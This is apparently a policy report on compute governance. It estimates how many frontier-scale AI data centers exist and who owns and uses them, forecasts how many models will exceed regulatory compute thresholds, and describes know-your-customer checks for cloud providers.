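The two overheads cover the other parts of each server and the equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Where nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then converts the total to H100e.

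The company disclosed its chips at Colossus 2, so the calculation can start with the chips instead of the power. SpaceX's share-offering documents describe a first phase of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Adding 14% for equipment outside the servers gives 239 megawatts of IT power, and at about 2.5 H100e per processor, the phase had 278,000 H100e. Satellite images from the previous month showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, which is reasonably close to the IT power estimate.

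A wrong guess about the chips can distort the count more than a wrong guess about the power. In June, Epoch AI put Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, at 130,000 H100e. The September data republished by Globaia lists the same site with about 213,000 H20 chips, each worth only about 0.15 H100e, for a total of 32,000. This revision moves the site from comfortably above the 100,000 line to just above 30,000.

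### Dating each phase and discounting plans

Large data centers open one building at a time, so any figure for a site's capacity needs a date. Epoch AI dates the buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images. In June 2025 the first building looked complete, and some of its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears, a sign that the blades were turning, so Epoch AI counted it as operating, with 19,000 H100e. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour rose from the towers. Epoch AI did not count it until May, when the fans were moving and cars were parked outside. A third building opened by August and brought the site to 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 by late December and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. Counting the planned buildings as if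 they already existed would overstate the site's capacity by almost three quarters.

Announcements are a much worse guide than construction. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects half of all proposals above 100 megawatts to go ahead, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that companies will use about 25% of the planned power, which is a little too low on its own assumptions because the projects that fall short will still use some. The estimate is still a useful correction to lists that include every announcement. GPU Clusters listed a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia, planned for completion in 2031, which Epoch AI marked as uncertain. The newer database includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely.

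Even sites under construction run late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling, in February 2026, and that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would do so in May. Colossus 2 was still well short in April and reached 1 gigawatt around June. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power in early December, which would be less than a gigawatt in total even with a generous allowance for cooling. Sizes have been easier to predict than dates. The same forecast predicted a capacity of 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, and it now has 1,475,000.

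Estimates can also change quickly. On 27 November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites and estimated Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e. Within about a week, it listed 99 sites and had raised its Colossus 2 estimate by a third. Any published count should include the date of its data.

### The count

Epoch AI's June table gives dated capacities for 56 sites, excluding a row that was evidently a staff test entry. Of these, 34 reach 100,000 H100e by 6 December 2026, or 33 after correcting the entry for Zhangbei. The table below also corrects Prometheus, which the June data put at a million H100e by October but which had 770,000 in early December. It adds seven sites that Epoch AI has since documented: two in the United States, three in China, and one each in Norway and Australia. Each cell gives the number of sites at or above the given size in December 2026, then the number expected by April 2028.

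| Location | 30,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 → 47 | 31 → 38 | 9 → 22 | 2 → 9 |
| China | 4 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Malaysia | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Portugal | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Indonesia, Norway and Australia | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
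| EU gigafactories (planned) | none listed | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| **Total** | **53 → 57** | **33 → 42** | **10 → 25** | **2 → 10** |

Of the 33 sites with 100,000 H100e or more, 24 had reached that size in June. The other nine were forecast to reach it later, three of them on 1 December. At least one forecast was probably wrong. QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 H100e by mid-November, but it is not among the five largest sites in December. It must therefore be smaller than the fifth largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000). The other four are Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene (1,019,000), Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (818,000) and Prometheus.

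Estimation error matters most for sites near a size threshold. Epoch AI expects most of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about 80% of the time. In the June data for December, six sites have between 79,000 and 89,000 H100e and seven have between 100,000 and 150,000, so a typical error could move any of these 13 across the 100,000 threshold. Ten of the 13 are Google's, and Epoch AI infers their chips from the company's overall mix. A mistake about that mix would shift many of the estimates in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

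The table also leaves out many of the 99 sites because Epoch AI found them after June, and they are not all small. The June sites would account for about 9.7 million H100e in early September if every phase opened on schedule, while the September database listed 86 sites with a total of 13.9 million H100e. Some of the difference comes from revised estimates, but if all of it came from the 30 new sites, they would average about 140,000 H100e each. The actual December count of sites for the 100,000 H100e threshold could well be above 40.

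The figures for 2028 are less certain. Six of the ten sites expected to have a million H100e by April 2028 reach that size only after 10 November 2027, so a five-month delay at all six would cut the April count from ten to four. Other sites would raise the count, since the June data have no dated capacity for five of OpenAI's Stargate sites, including one in New Mexico that Epoch AI now expects to reach 1,750 megawatts in 2028.

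Growth in Epoch AI's list overstates how fast clusters are multiplying. The list grew from 13 sites at its launch in November 2025 to 75 in early August 2026 and 99 in December, but much of that increase came from adding sites that already existed. The June data include 22 sites that had already passed 30,000 H100 equivalents on the day of the launch. Among the sites in the June data, the number at or above 30,000 rose from 22 to 39 between November 2025 and June 2026, and the number at or above 100,000 rose from 10 to 24. Even at this slower rate, a regulator who wanted to inspect every site of at least 100,000 H100 equivalents would have had more than twice as many to visit after seven months.

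The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster still, doubling about every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, it got growth rates of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. It expects a pause in this growth until the second half of 2027, since no site under construction should be much larger than Colossus 2 before then.

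### How many clusters could be missing

Chip sales limit how many undiscovered clusters there can be. At the end of March 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's database had 5.2 million H100e in operation. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, a cutoff that allows three months for installation. The database therefore held about 26% of the total. The other 15 million H100e would make 500 clusters of 30,000 each, or 150 clusters of 100,000.

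Epoch AI has found many more sites since then, but the industry has been installing chips faster than researchers can locate them, so the maximum number of clusters that could be missing from the database has risen. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of the world total. It contained 13.9 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 32 million. The missing 18 million or so would be enough for 590 clusters of 30,000 or 177 of 100,000. Such estimates are very uncertain. Across the 90% interval for December's coverage estimate, the missing compute ranges from about 25% to more than 200% of the compute in the database.

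The real number of missing clusters is probably far below these ceilings. There would be 590 only if every missing chip were in a cluster of exactly the minimum size. Many chips are instead in smaller groups at cloud companies' ordinary data centers, universities and businesses, and others are in warehouses awaiting installation or have already worn out. Some clusters are also much larger than the minimum, which leaves fewer chips for others. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, and doubts that many are larger than the ones it has found. If half of the missing 18 million H100e were in groups too small to count, and the rest were in clusters averaging 60,000, there would be 150 missing clusters. That is about three times the number in the table but only a quarter of the ceiling. Nobody has measured how the missing chips are divided, so the 150 figure only illustrates how quickly the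 ceiling falls under ordinary assumptions.

Some of the missing clusters are likely to be large, however. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and companies may have refitted some of those with new chips. The usual method of searching can also miss the standard buildings of Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. These buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but according to Epoch AI one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

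### China

Only three of the 86 sites in the September database were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest landlords and the largest tenant, ByteDance, have never listed on a stock exchange, so they publish little. The article tracks more than 1,000 facilities with a total of over 24 gigawatts. That is more than all of Epoch AI's sites combined, but it includes data centers of every kind, many of them built for ordinary websites and partly empty.

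For AI clusters, studying the few likely candidates closely gives better evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the rate reported for the area, which lowers the estimate to 216 megawatts when all four buildings are running. The three already operating held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time.

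The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The site is therefore almost certainly frontier-scale, but it could be above or below the 100,000 threshold. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. They could have missed a larger site, but it would need a great many chips from a limited supply.

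Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100e each, they come to about 690,000 H100e, enough for at most 23 clusters of 30,000 or six of 100,000. More than a tenth of the 910Cs were already at Horinger. The 600,000 older 910B chips would add more. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so China may have a few dozen frontier-scale clusters at the very most, and probably fewer. Even so, the count of four Chinese sites is surely too low. A count of sites inside China also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that, according to Everlyn and colleagues, Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

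### When several sites work as one cluster

A count of sites gives the size of the largest possible training run only if each run stays within one site. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, thousands of times in a run, so the links between them must be very fast. Within a building, cabling provides that speed. Between campuses, developers can lay dedicated fibre, or they can let each group of chips train separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. The second approach needs far less bandwidth, which makes training over the ordinary internet possible.

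Sources disagree on how often developers link large campuses to train models. Epoch AI wrote in June that it was uncommon and that developers had shown it to work only below frontier scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reported in 2025 that developers had already trained several frontier models this way. Both could be right, since frontier models from two or three years ago used far less compute than today's. Data Center Richness describes training across campuses as a growing focus for the industry, which suggests that Epoch AI's description may soon be out of date.

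The most ambitious claim comes from China. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a network linking computing centers in 40 cities began operating in December 2025 and achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. The figure comes from the network's operators, and Introl sells data center services. It is hard to draw conclusions about frontier training without knowing what the network ran and on how many chips. But if the figure held for large training runs, China's shortage of big sites would matter much less, because developers could combine many medium-sized ones.

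For now, few developers need to link sites to match the largest known training runs. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although laboratories rarely disclose such figures and newer models may well have used more. A run of that size takes about 162,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and about two dozen of the sites in the table should each be able to handle it alone. Linking campuses becomes necessary for runs several times larger than the biggest site can handle, and attractive to anyone who wants to avoid detection.

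Decentralised runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller but growing. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters, and its developers pre-trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than Grok 4 and 20 times less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. About 150 H100s could do the same work in 90 days. The run exceeded the Commission's 10^23 rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but no known decentralised run has reached 10^25.

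If someone split a training run across many small sites, a list of large sites would not help find it. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP could be split across five sites of 6,500 H100e, each drawing less than 6 megawatts with the newest Nvidia chips. Split across 50 sites of 650 H100s, it would draw about a megawatt at each. All of these sites would be far below Epoch AI's 100-megawatt line, and from above they would look like any other small data center. The cluster would then be a set of chips working on the same model rather than a single place, and the developer and the providers who rent out the machines are the ones who could identify that set. A rule that applies to clusters therefore has to define when linked data centers count as one cluster.

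A sensible count would record, for every owner or operator, the capacity of each site and the combined capacity of all the sites connected by fast private links. Inspectors can use the site capacities to decide where to go, while the combined capacity limits how large a training run can be. Satellite images can provide a good estimate of each site's capacity but not of the combined capacity, because the fibre between sites runs underground and the contracts for it are private.

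## How many organisations can use those clusters to train a frontier model

About 35 known AI data centers should now hold at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each. Only about nine companies own the chips in them, and about seven use them. Five of those seven are the developers with the most compute. Over the past year the number of large sites more than tripled, while the number of owners nearly doubled. Many more organisations than these can train a model above a fixed threshold such as the EU's, and their number grows every year because algorithms improve and chips get cheaper.

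### Owners and users of the largest sites

Epoch AI's June data, corrected as described above, show 33 sites with at least 100,000 H100e in December. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) adds two Meta sites, Aiken (147,000 H100e) and Los Lunas (134,000), for a total of 35. The table groups the sites by the owner of the chips, who often doesn't own the building. Capacities are Epoch AI's latest estimates for some sites and its June forecasts for the rest.

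| Chip owner | Sites | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Named users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 2,090 | None |
| Meta | 8 | 1,830 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 1,750 | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Cursor |
| Microsoft | 4 | 1,580 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Amazon | 3 | 1,500 | Anthropic |
| Oracle | 1 | 1,020 | OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 410 | Microsoft at one site, none at the other |
| Fluidstack | 1 | 290 | Anthropic, G42 |
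| G42 | 1 | 250 | OpenAI |
| Unknown | 1 | 490 | None |
| **Total** | **35** | **11,210** | |

SpaceXAI was called xAI before SpaceX acquired it. CoreWeave and Fluidstack are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Meta's eight sites include QTS Cedar Rapids, which Epoch AI assigns to Meta only speculatively. The site's current capacity is unclear, so Meta's capacity total excludes it.

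Five owners hold 29 of the 35 sites and 78% of the capacity. The seven named users are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Cursor and G42. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, a maker of coding tools, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026). That leaves six separate companies, but Google surely uses many of its own sites, so the total is still seven.

Fourteen sites have no named user. Twelve of them belong to Google, and a regulator could ask Google who uses them. It could also ask CoreWeave about its site in Denton, Texas. It would be harder to find out who uses the remaining site, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, because Epoch AI names neither the owner of the chips nor the user. Epoch AI forecasts that this site will have about 490,000 H100e, enough for 15 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

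The ten sites that had reached 100,000 H100e by November 2025 belonged to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. By June, Meta, CoreWeave and Fluidstack also owned sites of that size. Google and Meta own nine of the eleven sites added since June, and G42 is the only new owner.

Smaller sites have a wider range of owners. Counting every site of at least 30,000 H100e adds Alibaba, Huawei and three newer cloud companies: Nscale in Portugal, Nebius in New Jersey and Firmus in Melbourne. That makes 14 named owners, and ByteDance is probably another. But new owners do not always bring new developers. According to the data that Globaia republishes, Microsoft uses Nscale's site and probably Nebius's too.

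Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft has its own laboratory, but it appears much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Epoch AI cautions that it knows the US industry best, and that developers with less compute, including the leading Chinese laboratories, can still be competitive. The number of developers capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run is therefore somewhat higher than five.

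### Developers with several suppliers

Anthropic uses six of the 35 sites, under three owners (Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack). It is the only named user at four of the six, which together hold about 1.8 million H100e. It also rents from Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so it probably uses some of the Google sites with no named user. OpenAI also uses six sites under three owners (Microsoft, Oracle and G42), and it rents from CoreWeave. Each supplier sees only the computing it provides to these developers.

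Semafor's *AWS’ massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* reports that Amazon's Project Rainier has a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic uses most of the chips to run finished models. It trains on some of them in the evenings and pauses those runs during the day when customers need the capacity. An estimate of Anthropic's training compute based on the number of chips would therefore be far too high. An estimate based on records of chip-hours would also be too high unless the records separated training from other work.

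The user of a large site can change without any construction. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The site has 276,000 H100e, so at 40% utilisation Anthropic could complete a 10^26 FLOP run there in about 11 days. From June, Anthropic also had access to Colossus 2, alongside SpaceXAI and Cursor. Satellite photographs of the two sites would not have shown that a different company could now train models there.

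Microsoft rents chips from newer cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta owns more compute than most companies but still rents from Google and CoreWeave. Outside investors jointly own some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will jointly own Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, which is fine for research, but a law that put duties on a cluster's "owner" would have to define the owner as the investors, the company that controls the chips or the company that operates them.

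### Who owns the rest of the world's AI chips

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of AI computing. In the GPU Clusters database that Pilz and colleagues compiled, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private ones. In May 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest private one.

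The database covered only a small part of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI has since deprecated it in favour of the database of sites. Pilz and colleagues believed the distribution was still broadly representative. If anything, the private share was probably higher than 80%, because public supercomputers appear in published rankings while companies often say little about their clusters.

In the same database, about three-quarters of capacity was in the United States and 15% was in China. Epoch AI later estimated from chip sales that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 15% is the share of known cluster capacity located in China, while the 5% is based on who owns the chips and leaves out smuggled ones. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips would raise the Chinese companies' share to about 8%.

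Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Ownership is highly concentrated, but the other 29% was about 5.9 million H100e, enough for nearly 200 frontier-scale clusters.

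Use is less concentrated than ownership. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs products, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. A newcomer with enough money could rent some of this capacity, so the supply of chips does not by itself limit frontier training to these five developers. But the newcomer would have to outbid them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

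### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

No public register lists the organisations that have trained a model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so researchers forecast the number of models instead. Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI, which they assume grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They average two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, giving the lower one three times as much weight. They assume that developers use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

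Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and most of the rest went to models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. Earlier years followed a similar pattern, so they assume it will continue. They draw models at random from each size range until the compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest training run.

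Epoch AI made a separate forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starting from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. The last column of the table shows its figures, and the other columns come from Kumar and Manning. All figures are cumulative. The ranges in the middle columns are 90% intervals, and those in the last column run from Epoch AI's conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

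| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, separate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | no figure |
| 2029 | no figure | no figure | 235 (61–528) |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's rises faster after that. Both probably undercount at the lower threshold. They draw on a database of notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train, and a model far behind the leaders is less likely to qualify. When Epoch AI published its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable. By 2028 a model just above 10^25 FLOP will also be far behind the leaders. The forecasts also overcount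 in some ways, for instance by including models available only in China, to which the EU's rules would not apply.

Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on the same years. Its 90% intervals contained every observed count, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same result on other years would be.

There is little public evidence about the actual number of models. Epoch AI's list of disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the latest from mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. That is consistent with a forecast of 45 by the end of the year. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. Epoch AI has since added Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. That makes three known models above 10^26, far fewer than the 24 to 30 that had been forecast by now.

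This gap is more likely due to secrecy than to a shortage of large models. Epoch AI had to infer training compute from test scores for many of the models on its list, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer, so the method has become less useful as those models have spread. Hardware is not the constraint, since a single site with 100,000 H100e could train about twelve models of 10^26 FLOP in a year if it did nothing else. The notices that developers send to the European Commission should give a better count for the 10^25 threshold.

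The 33 models came from 12 developers in at least four countries. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI trained 23 of them, and Saudi Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, Nvidia and Z.ai trained the other ten. By mid-2025, then, the number of developers with a model above the EU's threshold was already more than twice the number in the group with the most compute.

Neither forecast includes the number of developers. The list averaged 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, there would be 60 developers above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models. If no new developers appeared, the existing 12 would need to average about 14 models each, which is plausible for the most active ones (OpenAI already had eight). The true figure is probably between 12 and 60. Kumar and Manning mention xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals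 at the largest scale, but only xAI is now among the five with the most compute.

The number of models above a given compute threshold would rise even if the number of developers fell. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest clusters levels off and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Epoch AI still forecasts 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 in this scenario, because chips improve while the threshold stays fixed.

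### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning propose instead setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could set it at a tenth of that run and announce the figure every three months, so developers would know in advance whether a planned model was covered. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 16,200 H100s could perform in 90 days. This threshold would be five times the EU's and half of California's.

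The number of models above such a threshold stays fairly steady because the largest run grows along with total training compute. Suppose the largest run uses a share s of all training compute in a year, and the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. There would be 0.9 ÷ s of these models if all were as large as the largest, and 9 ÷ s if all were a tenth of its size. If s is 20%, that gives between 4.5 and 45 models. Total compute appears in neither expression, so it can grow tenfold without changing the range.

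The steadiness therefore also follows largely from an assumption about how developers divide their compute among models, and the count would change if they began to spread it over many medium-sized ones. The historical record is fairly reassuring. From 2020 to 2023, the yearly number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7, 19, 16 and 11, while the cumulative number above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54.

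The largest training run can also stop growing. Kumar and Manning's median for 2024 is 31 models, about twice as many as for later years, because the largest model they had on record for that year, GPT-4o, was slightly smaller than the largest from 2023. The threshold therefore did not rise, and other developers had time to catch up. A narrower threshold, at about a third of the largest run, would cover 6 to 8 models a year from 2025 to 2028, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

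A moving threshold has two practical weaknesses. The regulator must know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. One company can also raise the threshold for everyone. If SpaceXAI devoted all of Colossus 2 to a single run for 90 days, it would use about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would rise to a tenth of that, 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model on the scale of Claude Opus 4 would no longer be covered, even though it would be just as capable as one trained before the change.

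Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A moving threshold suits only the second kind of risk.

### What happens when a capability gets cheaper every year

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and better chips reduce the price of that compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more actors can reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each actor can get better performance from the same investment. Large investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first.

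Suppose that some worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026, and that better algorithms cut this by a factor of three each year. That rate is a middling assumption, since existing estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose also that the run initially costs $500 million and that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. The last column compares the compute needed for the capability with that of the leading training run, which starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, as the largest runs have since 2020.

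| December | Compute needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost | Leading run as a multiple of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | $500 million | 5 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,800 | $130 million | 75 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | $33 million | 1,100 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | $8 million | 17,000 |

At first, the developer needs a frontier-scale cluster to reach a given capability. Two years later, it can reach the same capability with 3,600 H100s, or with newer chips of the same total capacity that draw about 3 megawatts. A satellite survey would not detect a data center that small. The training compute needed falls below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after 25 months. Reaching the EU's threshold would take almost four years at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress and about 17 months at the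 fastest.

Meanwhile, the leading developer moves further ahead in compute. Its lead in capability may not grow as much, since returns to extra compute may diminish. But it will probably reach new capabilities first, so regulators who watch the leaders get some warning before those capabilities spread. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP would take about three and a half years to match a model trained today with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If instead its budget stayed fixed and falling chip prices let it buy more compute, it would take just under three years.

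These figures probably overstate how much warning regulators would get, because the best freely downloadable model is already only about half a year behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. The example also ignores that followers increase their spending and can train on the outputs of stronger models.

### Where oversight still deals with few actors

Oversight of the most capable models at any given time still involves few organisations. Five developers have the most compute, and nine named companies own the chips at nearly all of the largest known sites. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run would cover about 15 new models a year. A regulator could have a dedicated team for each of these five developers. New sites make little difference as long as the same companies build and rent them. The main exceptions are sites like DayOne Nusajaya, where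 a very large amount of compute has no publicly known owner or user.

Fixed thresholds lose this advantage over time. The EU's threshold has probably lost it already, with 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The 10^26 threshold in California and New York should keep it for a couple more years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about as many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027 as exceeded 10^25 by the end of 2025. Both state laws will continue to place their heaviest duties on a small number of companies, but only because their revenue tests exclude newcomers.

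Oversight is weakest when it aims to keep a particular dangerous capability out of most people's hands. It assumes that only a few actors can develop the capability, which stops being true even if no new large clusters appear, because small clusters are eventually enough. Rules for the biggest chip owners would still cover most of the world's compute, but a developer who needs 3,600 chips can rent them from many other companies.

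## How providers identify the customers who rent their chips

A compute provider always knows who pays its invoices, but the payer may be a reseller or a subsidiary, and US law has mostly left providers to decide whether to look further. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to do so, but it has not put the requirement into force. Since 19 November 2026, a narrower export rule has required suppliers to check whether data centers abroad serve companies from China and certain other countries. A regulator cannot learn from this rule who is training a large model, and the main bill before Congress would not change that.

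### The steps of a KYC scheme

Banks use know-your-customer checks to stop criminals from moving money under false names. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) made the first full proposal to extend these checks to compute. They wanted to give the US government early warning of sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls, which restricted sales of chips but not rentals. They also argued that rentals allow finer control than sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and end its access at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't take back a chip it has shipped.

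Suppose Alder, the invented cloud company from the earlier example, receives an order from Cedar, a new firm in Singapore, for 4,000 H100s over 90 days. Alder must first decide whether the order is large enough to require a check. Banks check everyone who opens an account, but most cloud customers rent too little computing to train a large model. Egan and Heim therefore propose a compute threshold that regulators revise over time. The trigger could be the number of chips a customer holds at once, which is clear from the order, or the customer's total use over a period, which also covers those who train slowly on fewer chips. Cedar's order is 8.6 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a trigger set at the EU's threshold would cover it.

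Alder then establishes who Cedar is and who owns it. It collects Cedar's registration documents, address and source of payment, and follows the chain of shareholders up to a parent company or to individuals. If the rule counts only stakes of 25% or more as ownership, Alder would find no owner for a company with five investors holding 20% each. A good definition of an owner therefore also includes anyone who controls the company in practice.

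Alder then assesses the risk. It compares the names with sanctions lists and with the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also asks what Cedar wants the chips for and considers whether the answer is plausible. A firm with six employees and no published work would need to explain its request further. Alder keeps records of these answers, the chips supplied and the hours used, and checks again if Cedar's owners change during the contract.

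What Alder must report depends on the scheme's purpose. Egan and Heim want providers to report high-risk customers, which suits a government looking for sanctions evaders. Compute-based oversight would gain more from reports on every customer above the trigger, because a reputable developer can train a very large model without arousing suspicion. A regulator could also compare the provider's report with the developer's own notice.

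If Alder finds that Cedar lied, it refuses the order or suspends the service. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a mistaken suspension would usually delay Cedar's run rather than ruin it. Alder would still want some legal protection for acting in good faith and a contract that permits suspension.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made most of these steps compulsory, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The proposal grew out of concern about foreign hackers who rent American servers, which had led President Trump to order customer checks in January 2021 through Executive Order 13984. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report on AI training.

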